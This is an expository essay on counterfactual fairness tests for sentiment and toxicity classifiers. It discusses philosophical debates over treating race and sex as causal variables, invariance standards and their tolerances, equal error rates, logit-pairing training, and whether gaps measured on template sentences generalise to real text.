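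On this view, Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything*, it is natural to place the treatment at the moment the decision maker first perceives the trait. The timing affects what an analyst may hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case about traffic stops in North Carolina in which the judge faulted a statistical expert for not accounting for how drivers behaved toward the police. But an officer who has already seen that a driver is Latino may judge the driver's behavior more harshly, so adjusting for the officer's account of that behavior could remove some of the discrimination from the estimate.

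A sentiment system receives a finished text, so on this view the researcher may change the word that identifies the person and hold everything else fixed. But the idea of perception fits some sentiment systems poorly. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word never works out anyone's race, so changing a name does not change how it perceives race. It might still give "Jabari" a lower weight than "Jack", which would lower the score of every text about someone called Jabari.

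*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) proposes instead that race consists of many elements, some of which can vary separately. It recommends two kinds of study. One measures the effect of exposing people to a racial cue, as résumé audits do with names. The other varies one element within a racial group. Comparing Jabari with DaQuan, two Black names associated with different social classes, comes close to the second kind.

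Treating race as a bundle of elements helps explain why different wordings can give different results, since they may change different elements. But Weinberger objects that it doesn't explain why researchers choose the names they do. They replace Emily with Lakisha, rather than with another name common among white women, because that swap changes what the reader learns about the person's race. Weinberger therefore regards the name as a proxy for race, not a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor assumes one element can change while the rest keep their meaning and effects.

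### The objection to "everything else the same"

An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a US employment case that Pearl cites in support of a causal theory of discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann argues that this condition makes no sense if race is a social construct. The argument goes roughly as follows:

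1. The counterfactual model defines discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while the person stays otherwise identical.
2. Race is not a physical trait. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions made it a social status, and skin color and names matter because they mark that status.
3. Because of that status, people interpret a person's other characteristics differently.
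4. Two people of different races with the same credentials are therefore not identical apart from race.
5. To make them identical, a researcher would have to cancel all those differences in meaning. Only a bare sign, such as skin color, would be left, and that is not what race is.

A high school diploma illustrates the third and fourth steps. Segregation has made schools in Black and white neighborhoods differ in quality, so an employer may value the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then make other assumptions about how the applicant got there. Adding a test score has similar problems. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential.

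The fifth step matters because of what makes discrimination wrong. An employer who rejects people with freckles is being irrational, but we don't have special laws against it. We have laws against racial discrimination because of what race means in society. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. On this account, nobody can measure discrimination neutrally and then decide whether it is wrong, because choosing what to hold fixed already depends on a view of what people are owed.

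Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, both wearing identical skirts. Suppose the man gets fewer offers. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on whether employers are entitled to expect men and women to dress differently. Neither this experiment nor a second one in which the man wears trousers can settle that.

The choice can also determine who wins in court. In 18 robbery stings in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge still refused to order the government to hand over evidence about how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants couldn't identify any white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and whom the agents had then left alone. Discrimination becomes harder to prove when a court requires the two groups to match more closely.

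Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can be good evidence of discrimination. In her view, this is because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials should get the same response, not because the researcher has isolated race.

The fifth step of the argument does not apply well to counterfactual pairs, because the researcher isn't trying to cancel any meanings. Suppose a system has learned that "assertive" is praise in texts about men and criticism in texts about women. Changing "He was assertive" to "She was assertive" keeps the adjective but changes which of these learned associations applies. The test rightly counts the resulting drop in score. The fourth step does apply. The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, but calling them "identical except for gender" is too strong if gender affects how readers and systems interpret the other words.

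### Sex in causal diagrams

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument about the diagrams that Pearl and others use to represent causes. Its main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

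Pearl draws one arrow from sex to admission, for direct discrimination, and another path from sex to admission through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect in one department, we imagine that everyone applies to mathematics, and then change only the sex stated on the application form. This requires modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that we can alter without altering the others.

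Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular in this way, and compare it with being Catholic. Going to Sunday Mass and accepting the pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of it. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, a modular diagram would still represent "Catholic" as the same thing, with the same effects on everything else. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society. If equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, sex might mean something different. The "direct effect" of sex in that imagined world would then be a poor guide to discrimination in ours.

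The argument is about what social categories mean in general, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual cases can vary. We can tell a decision maker that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and observe the decision. A counterfactual pair makes the same kind of individual change. Replacing "boy" with "girl" in one sentence doesn't alter what "girl" means in English or what the system learned about the word in training. The researcher can also change one word of the input and leave the rest alone. The edit effect is therefore well defined even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right about sex. Their argument counts against interpreting the edit effect as the effect of gender apart from everything that society associates with it.

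### Changing the signal instead

Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but defends experiments that change a signal of it. The proposal has three variables: a category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name; and an outcome Y, such as a callback from an employer. People in category c usually have signal s, and people in c′ usually have s′. The researcher changes S from s to s′ and observes Y. The applicant's race stays the same, but the applicant now has a name they might plausibly have had if their race were different.

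Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Society decides that originals are worth more, but a painting's authenticity is still distinct from its label. Likewise, race can be a social status and still be distinct from the names and other signs by which people recognize it.

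Weinberger also reuses Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss that people are responding to royal status. Weinberger agrees that such a test can't explain why Royals rank higher or show whether the custom is wrong, but argues that giving a cape and stick to someone who isn't a Royal is a good way to find out whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently.

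This account suits sentiment systems better than the one based on perception, because it doesn't require the system to form a belief about anyone. The words do have to signal the attribute reliably. "Boy" and "girl" clearly signal gender, but names vary in how reliably they signal race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for instance, left Maurice and Jerome out of their résumé audit because people didn't reliably identify them as Black names, although birth records showed that they were disproportionately African American.

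Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019) make a more modest claim in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where they say that they intervene on identity words in text, not on people. This avoids Holland's objection, but a result about identity words applies to gender or race only if something like Weinberger's account connects the two.

Weinberger also acknowledges limits to this account. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a woman playing Donald Trump and a man playing Hillary Clinton, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, partly because he smiled so much. But audiences may judge a smile differently depending on whether a man or a woman is smiling, so perhaps the male actor should have smiled less. Once gestures, tone and jokes all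 count as signals, there is no obvious place to stop adjusting the performance. Weinberger accepts that claims about discrimination then have no clear causal interpretation.

Short templates mostly avoid this problem because the person word is often the only signal of gender, but longer texts do not. If a review says that an actor "looked handsome in his uniform", the version about a woman could keep "handsome" or change it to "beautiful". Keeping "handsome" changes fewer words but makes the description less usual. A writer would more probably have chosen "beautiful", but some of the difference in score may then come from the adjectives.

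Weinberger also says that manipulating signals can't show how to separate race from class, because choosing the signals already assumes a way to separate them. This affects the advice to match names on class. Comparing Jabari with a white name associated with similar education tests whether the system treats Black people differently from white people of the same class. If lower access to education is part of what race means in the United States, as Kohler-Hausmann's account suggests, matching also removes part of what the test was meant to study. An unmatched comparison keeps that part, but also includes any bias against poor people that is unrelated to race.

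Rose (2023), an economist, also treats race as a social construct. In Rose's model, people use what they observe about someone both to judge the person's race and to make decisions. Rose uses the model to show that researchers need to measure how differently decision makers classify two individuals, instead of relying on the race recorded in the data. This measurement would show how strongly each name signals race, but not whether to match the names on class.

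### One sentence, two tests

Weinberger discusses a legal example, from work that Kohler-Hausmann co-wrote, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, the employer would still have fired him, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. The facts about the employer are the same in both comparisons.

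The same choice arises with the sentence "He spent the weekend with his husband." To test for gender bias, a researcher could change it to either of these:

- "She spent the weekend with her husband."
- "She spent the weekend with her wife."

The first version changes only one person's gender, but it also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. The second keeps the couple same-sex but changes both people's genders.

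Suppose that a system gives these valence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | husband | wife |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| She | 0.52 | 0.46 |

These invented scores follow two rules. The system subtracts 0.06 if the couple is same-sex and 0.02 if the sentence starts with "She". If the original sentence uses "He" and "husband", changing only "He" to "She" raises the score from 0.48 to 0.52. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well gives a score of 0.46, which is lower than the original. A researcher who changed only the pronoun would report a bias against men, and one who changed both words would report a bias against women.

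The choice would also affect a test on ordinary text. Imagine a collection of sentences about men and their spouses, of which 95% mention a wife and 5% a husband. A program that changes "he" to "she" but keeps the spouse would produce mostly same-sex couples. The average change in score would be

0.95 × (0.46 − 0.54) + 0.05 × (0.52 − 0.48) = −0.074.

A program that also swaps "husband" and "wife" would measure a change of −0.02 in every sentence. Most of the first program's "gender effect" comes from the system's response to same-sex couples.

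Either choice is reasonable. A researcher who sees the expectation that men marry women as part of what gender means would keep the spouse fixed, so that a penalty for breaking the expectation counts as gender bias. A researcher who tests separately for bias by sexual orientation would keep the type of couple fixed, to avoid counting the same penalty twice. Writing "spouse" in both sentences avoids the choice, but the test may then miss the penalty for same-sex couples. If researchers publish the average for each of the four versions, readers can make either comparison, though they still need a reason to call one of them the effect of gender.

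## Should the score always stay the same?

The idea that both sentences in a pair should get the same score comes from research on decisions about people, such as how much to charge them for insurance. Researchers simplified the test when they applied it to text, and the simpler version measures something different.

### From decisions about people to swapped words

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the attribute, X the other recorded facts about the person, U the unrecorded background factors that the attribute doesn't influence, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

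P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whose actual record is x and a. The left side is the probability of the prediction y with the attribute as it is, and the right side is its probability if the attribute had been a′. Calculating the right side requires a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else about the person. The analyst infers U from the record, sets the attribute to a′, works out what the other facts would have been, and makes the prediction again.

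Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. A simple version of the model is X = A + U, where X is the preference for red cars, A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A member of the group with X = 3 therefore has U = 2, and would have had X = 2 if A had been 0. The table compares two ways of setting this driver's price.

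| Price based on | Actual record (A = 1, X = 3) | Only A changed (A = 0, X = 3) | A and its effects changed (A = 0, X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

By Kusner and colleagues' definition, the price based on X is unfair, because the driver pays more for a taste that comes from race, and the price based on X − A is fair. Under a test that changes only A, as a word swap does, the price based on X passes and the price based on X − A fails. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* makes both kinds of change to tables of personal data. One version flips only the attribute, and the other also uses a language model to adjust whatever else the model predicts the attribute affects.

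Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Kusner and colleagues when they write that a model's output should stay the same when the demographic variable changes, but their own test sentences change only the words for the person. They therefore measure only the direct effect of those words, which is the better choice for sentiment. If a writer called a conversation with a girl "irritating" but would have called the same conversation with a boy "fine", Kusner and colleagues' 2017 definition of fairness would require both descriptions to get the same score. That requirement suits an insurer, who arguably shouldn't charge people for the consequences of their race, but not a program meant to measure the attitude in a text, even when that attitude is prejudiced.

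The definition has also drawn criticism in its own field. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that anyone who applies it must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition amounts to demographic parity, an older standard that requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. That would be a poor standard for sentiment. If texts that mention women are more often complaints than texts that mention men, a system could satisfy it only by scoring some texts wrongly.

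### A standard for text, with a tolerance

Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to text. They began with a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their standard, counterfactual token fairness, uses a list of identity words. Let f(x) be the system's output for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by swapping an identity word in x for another on the list. The system meets the standard if

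|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

The tolerance ε is the largest score difference that the researcher will accept, and the definition doesn't specify its value. If the sentence about the boy scores 0.30 and the one about the girl 0.26, the pair passes with ε = 0.05 and fails with ε = 0.01. A system fails if even one pair exceeds the limit, but it can pass despite a consistent bias. If it scored the woman's sentence 0.04 lower in every pair, it would pass with ε = 0.05, although the signed mean difference would reveal the bias. In their experiments, Garg and colleagues report the average size of the gap instead of a pass or fail.

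### The argument for invariance in sentiment

The case for equal sentiment scores doesn't have to rest on fairness at all. It can go like this:

1. The sentiment of a text depends on the words that express a feeling or judgement, and on how they combine.
2. Changing "boy" to "girl" leaves those words and their combination as they were.
3. So both sentences deserve the same score, and a system that gives them different scores is wrong about at least one.

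Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, seem to accept something like this. They give sentiment analysis as an example of a task in which words for social groups play no special role, whereas in hate speech the group under attack is part of what makes a statement hateful. Garg and colleagues, however, expect some pairs to deserve different outputs in sentiment analysis too, and warn that such pairs may be harder to identify than in toxicity detection.

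Which view is right depends on the sentence, because the second step of the argument holds only for some edits. It seems sound for "The conversation with that boy was irritating", but it fails for a pair that Garg and colleagues discuss, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use "gay" as an insult but don't use "straight" that way, so the edit removes the word that expressed the judgement. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

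A pair can be asymmetric for one task and not for another. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) compares "I don't like this movie. It is so old" with the same text ending in "so gay". Only the second is clearly toxic, but both writers dislike the film, so a system that sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative should label both negative.

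Some words for people carry sentiment of their own, so if a test swaps a neutral word for a slur, a lower score is correct. Lohia gives the example of an internet comment complaining that English has no fun, non-derogatory word for the male equivalent of a tomboy, only words like "sissy". A program that paired "tomboy" with "sissy" would change the gender and add an insult. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that the Japanese word "gaijin" means roughly "foreigner" but is more negative.

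The edit can also change the meaning of the whole sentence when neither the original word nor its replacement is negative by itself. In one of Lohia's examples, "Who would read a book by a woman" becomes "Who would read a book by a man". The original is a sneer at women who write. The edited version is hard to read as a sneer because there is no familiar prejudice against men who write.

Names of public figures raise the same problem. In "[Name] lied to parliament", the negative sentiment comes from the verb, so the label should be the same for any politician, though language models often treat such names differently. But the sentiment of "Our new mayor is another [name]" depends on the name, so the score should be different for Hitler and Kennedy.

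These cases fit into one formula. Let s(x) be the score that a text deserves, and let Δ = s(x) − s(x′) be the difference that a pair deserves. The system's error on the pair is then

[R(x) − R(x′)] − Δ.

The usual tests assume that Δ, the correct difference between the two sentences' scores, is zero. If "That's so gay" should have a valence of 0.25 and "That's so straight" 0.50, then Δ is −0.25. A system that gives both sentences 0.40 gets a perfect invariance score, even though the difference between its scores is wrong by 0.25.

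Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say they designed their sentences so that Δ would always be zero. This is convincing for "he" and "she" in a short template, but less so for their German pair in which "him" becomes "the Turk". A writer who complains about an irritating conversation "with the Turk", when nationality is irrelevant to the complaint, may be expressing hostility that "with him" does not, so a slightly lower score could be right.

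### Whose feeling does the score describe?

The argument so far applies to systems that measure the sentiment expressed in the text. The case for invariance is weaker for systems that estimate what the writer felt or predict how readers will react.

The 2018 competition asked systems to predict the intensity of the writer's own emotion, so the person mentioned can be legitimate evidence. Someone whose daughter is miserable probably feels worse than someone whose neighbor is. Gender might also be informative. Suppose that people who write "The conversation with my husband was irritating" have an average anger of 0.50, and those who write the same about a wife average 0.46. The most accurate prediction for each group is its average. If the groups are the same size, a system that predicts 0.48 for both has an average squared error 0.0004 (0.02²) higher than one that predicts the two averages.

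That loss of accuracy is small, but it means we can no longer say that unequal scores must be mistaken. We have to say that the system shouldn't use gender even when that improves accuracy, which is a moral claim. Kusner and colleagues make a claim of this kind and accept some loss of accuracy for it. In their experiment on predicting first-year law school grades, the typical error was 0.873 for a model that used race, sex and all other features, compared with 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models.

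The question is even harder when a score predicts readers' reactions. Google's Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Fryer and colleagues tested, estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. If readers are quicker to take offense at a blunt woman than at a blunt man, an accurate estimate will be higher for the woman. An advertiser predicting how people will react to a slogan needs an estimate that reflects this prejudice, but a company ranking complaints by how strongly customers worded them does not.

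The three targets are easy to mix up in practice, because many of the labels used in training come from readers. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examined 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written to go with a known emotion such as disgust. Five annotators guessed the emotion with the emotion word removed. They were wrong 27.8% of the time about men's descriptions and 23.6% about women's. This result concerns the gender of the writer, not of a person mentioned in the text, but it means a system can match readers' labels perfectly and still misjudge men's feelings more often than women's.

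### What raters think of the pairs

Researchers can ask people whether a pair deserves equal scores. The most closely related studies did this for toxicity rather than sentiment. Dorner and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of comments that differed in the group mentioned, and asked whether a toxicity classifier should treat them alike. The workers said it should for more than 75% of the pairs. The remaining pairs are not necessarily all asymmetric, since word swaps can also produce nonsense such as "black house" for "White House". Dorner and colleagues stress that the answer depends on the task. Two biographies that differ only in gender may deserve the same treatment from an employer but not from a dating site.

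Fryer and colleagues found more agreement. Their raters judged that the edited comment deserved the same toxicity label as the original in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the editing method. But the researchers had left out toxic comments, because removing a slur often makes such a comment harmless. The raters were also three of the researchers, all white citizens of Western countries, as they acknowledge.

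No published study seems to have asked people to rate the sentiment of both sentences in such pairs, though one would be simple to run. Each rater should see only one sentence from a pair, because someone who sees "that boy" next to "that girl" will guess the purpose and may report what seems fair. The average ratings would then give an estimate of Δ. But if people rated the woman's sentence lower, the ratings alone couldn't show whether the sentence expresses more negative sentiment or the raters are prejudiced.

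### Equal scores can both be wrong

A system can pass an invariance test without being accurate. Answering "neutral" to everything is the extreme case, but milder ones occur in real experiments. When Garg and colleagues hid identity words from their toxicity classifier, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both received a toxicity score of 0.61. This eliminated the original gap of 0.96 between them, but the classifier now rated both harmless sentences as probably toxic, including one it had previously scored correctly.

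If both members of a pair deserve the same score s, accuracy does guarantee near-invariance:

|R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ |R(x) − s| + |R(x′) − s|.

If two scores are each within 0.05 of the correct score s, they can't differ by more than 0.10. But a small gap doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since they can be equal and both far from s.

The guarantee applies to individual sentences, though, so high average accuracy is not enough. Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck, a benchmark for hate speech detectors. Each of the 421 templates they used has versions about seven groups, and all the versions deserve the same label. Every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95 on the full benchmark. Yet one model, Hy4 Preview, gave different answers for different groups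 on 10.5% of the hateful templates. It missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For example, it classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

Another of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, made a mistake that invariance tests can't detect. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so swapping one group for another usually wouldn't have changed the wrong answer.

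Wang and Song's results show that invariance can be a useful standard for hate speech detection when the definition protects the compared groups equally, even though hate speech is the usual example of a task where invariance makes no sense. This makes the definition very important. When they added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess of missed statements about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and this omission was the reason given in Hy4's answers. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, but someone who read the definition literally might call them correct, in which case the pairs were asymmetric.

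### Equal error rates as an alternative

A researcher can compare how often a system is wrong about real texts that mention each group, instead of comparing edited texts. The usual standard is equality of odds. For a system with two labels, this requires that the share of truly positive texts the system labels positive be the same for every group, and so must the share of truly negative texts it labels negative.

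Garg and colleagues argue that a system can meet this standard and completely fail invariance, or the other way round. Their argument relies on two groups that appear in different contexts. Suppose that in a company's files, every text about a woman concerns a delivery and every text about a man concerns a repair. Here are two possible systems:

| | Delivery, woman (real) | Delivery, man (edited) | Repair, man (real) | Repair, woman (edited) |
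|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| System B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

System A makes no errors on the real texts, so its error rates are equal for men and women, but its label changes in every counterfactual pair. System B ignores gender, so its label never changes in those pairs, yet it is wrong about every man and no woman in the files.

A milder version of System B appears in Wang and Song's results. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Swapping the group could not have revealed those errors, because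 the sentences with reclaimed slurs have no counterparts about the other groups.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend equal error rates across groups for tasks like sentiment analysis, where group words play no special role. Their premise supports keeping the score the same at least as well, since a word with no role in the task shouldn't affect the answer. The better reason to check error rates is that they cover things counterfactual pairs leave out, such as whether the system understands the kinds of text in which a group usually appears. But if annotators misread one group more than another, error rates measured against their labels can be equal even when the system's actual accuracy differs between groups.

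### Training a system to be invariant

Garg and colleagues compared three ways of making a classifier invariant. The simplest is masking, which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Another is to add counterfactual copies of the training texts, each with the same label as the original. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

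Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|.

J measures how far the output is from the correct label y, and g(x) is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. E is the average over the possible edited versions x′. A larger λ gives equal scores more weight relative to correct ones.

The researchers trained each version ten times on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words, and held out other identity words for testing. The table shows the average gap in toxicity scores on harmless comments, and how much the share of comments the model classified correctly differed between groups.

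| Training | Gap, words used in training | Gap, other identity words | Group difference, harmless comments | Group difference, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Added copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking and logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the words used in training but did little for other words. Masking even made one comparison worse, widening the difference from 0.24 to 0.45. "Christian" was not on the training list, so "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 while the same sentence with "Jewish" scored 0.61. Added copies barely reduced the gap.

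The last two columns show that more invariant scores don't always bring more equal error rates. Masking and strong logit pairing narrowed the gap between groups on harmless comments but widened it on toxic ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but these models caught fewer of the toxic comments that contained identity words. Asymmetric pairs explain part of this. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 comments that only the ordinary model classified correctly, and one of them judged that 27 had an asymmetric counterpart. None of the 20 comments that only the logit-pairing model classified correctly had one.

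An obvious remedy is to leave the asymmetric pairs out of training. Garg and colleagues approximated this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected few asymmetric pairs. This failed to preserve the gap on toxic comments, which still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to represent the identity words almost as synonyms. It could therefore no longer distinguish an insult from a description by the identity word alone.

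Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use the language model GPT-2 to select pairs, keeping an edited sentence only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. For example, "Hispanics" can plausibly replace "Mexicans" in a demand that they go back where they came from, but "women" cannot. On posts from the social network Gab, a classifier trained with the penalty on these selected pairs had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as one trained without a penalty. Applying the penalty to all edited versions of non-hateful posts lowered the score to 70.0. But when the researchers chose between two edits themselves, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

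This filter would be risky for sentiment. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism when it mentions "Muslim" than when it mentions most other groups, so the method exempts the sentences that best fit a stereotype. This exemption is deliberate in hate speech detection, where stereotypes are a clue. In a sentiment system, those may be the sentences where a difference in scores between groups does the most harm. Dorner and colleagues' approach is safer because they train a classifier on the crowdworkers' judgements and use it to decide which pairs should get equal scores.

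Added training examples need a similar check. Lohia's method changes identity words, but it can also replace words that influenced the label with their opposites, so that "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman". The new text keeps the original label, so a sentiment analysis system trained on it would learn to score an insult as positive.

### Testing the pairs that should differ

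The October 2026 study *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* sorts its pairs before it tests anything. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of chatbot requests that differ only in race or gender, and a language model labelled them under a policy written with domain experts:

| Label | What the two answers should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same content in the same tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
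| Dependent | Differ, because the attribute changes the correct answer | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

The usual standard therefore doesn't apply to about a third of the pairs. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on a mixture of requests but equalized the answers only for invariant pairs. Three other language models then graded the answers, using separate criteria for each class of pair. For dependent pairs, the criteria favored answers that were improved by a specific use of the demographic information and penalized stereotypes.

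Selective training mostly worked. The grades for dependent answers fell under ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed near their starting level under both of the methods tested. However, on multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently, the method that best equalized invariant answers got fewer right than ordinary training did. On yes-or-no decisions about people, the demographic gap ended up equally large under all the methods.

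The researchers acknowledge that their labels are open to dispute. For example, their policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default, but others might label some of them differently. Chance-corrected agreement among the language models that graded the answers was also only fair.

The same three labels would work for sentiment pairs. "The conversation with that boy was irritating" is invariant and "That's so gay" is dependent, while the German complaint about "the Turk" might be agnostic. For dependent pairs, a test would check whether the scores differ in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, which requires collecting human ratings first.

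## What does a measured difference say about real use?

Most counterfactual tests use short sentences that mention one person and name one emotion or situation, while systems in use process reviews, posts and support messages, so a gap measured on the test sentences may not carry over to those texts.

### From templates to ordinary text

Text length is one reason a gap measured on templates can differ from the gap on real reviews. Suppose a system averages the values of the words in a text, and its word list gives "girl" a value 0.7 lower than "boy". "The conversation with that girl was irritating" has seven words, so replacing "boy" with "girl" lowers the score by 0.10. In a 200-word review, the same replacement lowers the score by 0.0035 if the word appears once and by 0.035 if it appears ten times. Systems that score words in context don't follow this simple rule, so no general formula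 converts a gap on templates into a gap on reviews.

The mix of content also matters. If δₖ is the average gap on texts of type k, and pₖ is the share of texts of that type, the overall gap is

Σ pₖ δₖ.

A template set fixes the share of each emotion by design. Suppose a system scores women 0.04 lower than men in angry sentences and 0.04 higher in joyful ones. A test with equal numbers of angry and joyful sentences finds an average gap of zero. On a complaints line where 80% of messages are angry and 20% joyful, women score 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.024 lower on average.

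Template sentences can also be unlike anything in the system's training data. In their work on cross-lingual transfer, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained systems on product reviews and tested them on sentences about conversations and feelings. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect how a system handles unfamiliar text, which could also explain why the bias varied so much between training runs. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no comparable test sets from other domains.

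### Tests on real sentences

For *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit and a fitness forum. They replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. On a scale from −1 to 1, the highest and lowest sentiment scores for the same comment differed by an average of 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the source.

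That range depends on the two most extreme names, and testing more names can only widen it. The standard deviation across names was much smaller, at 0.07 to 0.08. The experiment shows that names can change the scores of real comments, but it doesn't compare demographic groups. The researchers also chose these names because they were likely to carry strong associations.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested a toxicity model and found that names tended to change its score more when the original comment seemed less toxic (a correlation of −0.48). If sentiment systems behave similarly, names will affect mild or ambiguous messages more than template sentences with words like "enraged".

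Templates can also exaggerate bias. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) studied which pronoun GPT-2 predicts after a mention of an occupation, a different task from sentiment analysis. With templates such as "The metalsmith said that", the probabilities of "he" and "she" differed by 0.14 to 0.18 on average, depending on model size. With prompts made from Wikipedia sentences, they differed by 0.04 to 0.06.

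Much of the gap on templates had little to do with occupations. When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person", 56% to 77% of the gap remained. The gap also varied with the verb and conjunction, averaging 0.27 for "drove because" and 0.01 for "wanted that". But replacing the occupation didn't consistently remove the gap in the Wikipedia prompts either, and the researchers decline to call either kind of prompt more accurate.

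The best evidence that templates can represent real text comes from Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 varied, journalistic templates per task. They then calculated how much the name of each politician, party or company raised or lowered a model's sentiment scores, both in the templates and in real news and financial text. For two versions of Llama 3, the correlations between the effects in the two kinds of text were between 0.80 and 0.98.

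These correlations show that a name with a low score in the templates tends to have a low score in real text. They don't show that the differences are equally large, because Elbouanani and colleagues divided the scores for each sentence by their standard deviation across names. If names changed the scores only a tenth as much in real text, the correlation could be just as high. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender and location. The study therefore supports using a large, varied set of templates to learn which names are at a disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence about eleven fixed templates or the size of a demographic gap.

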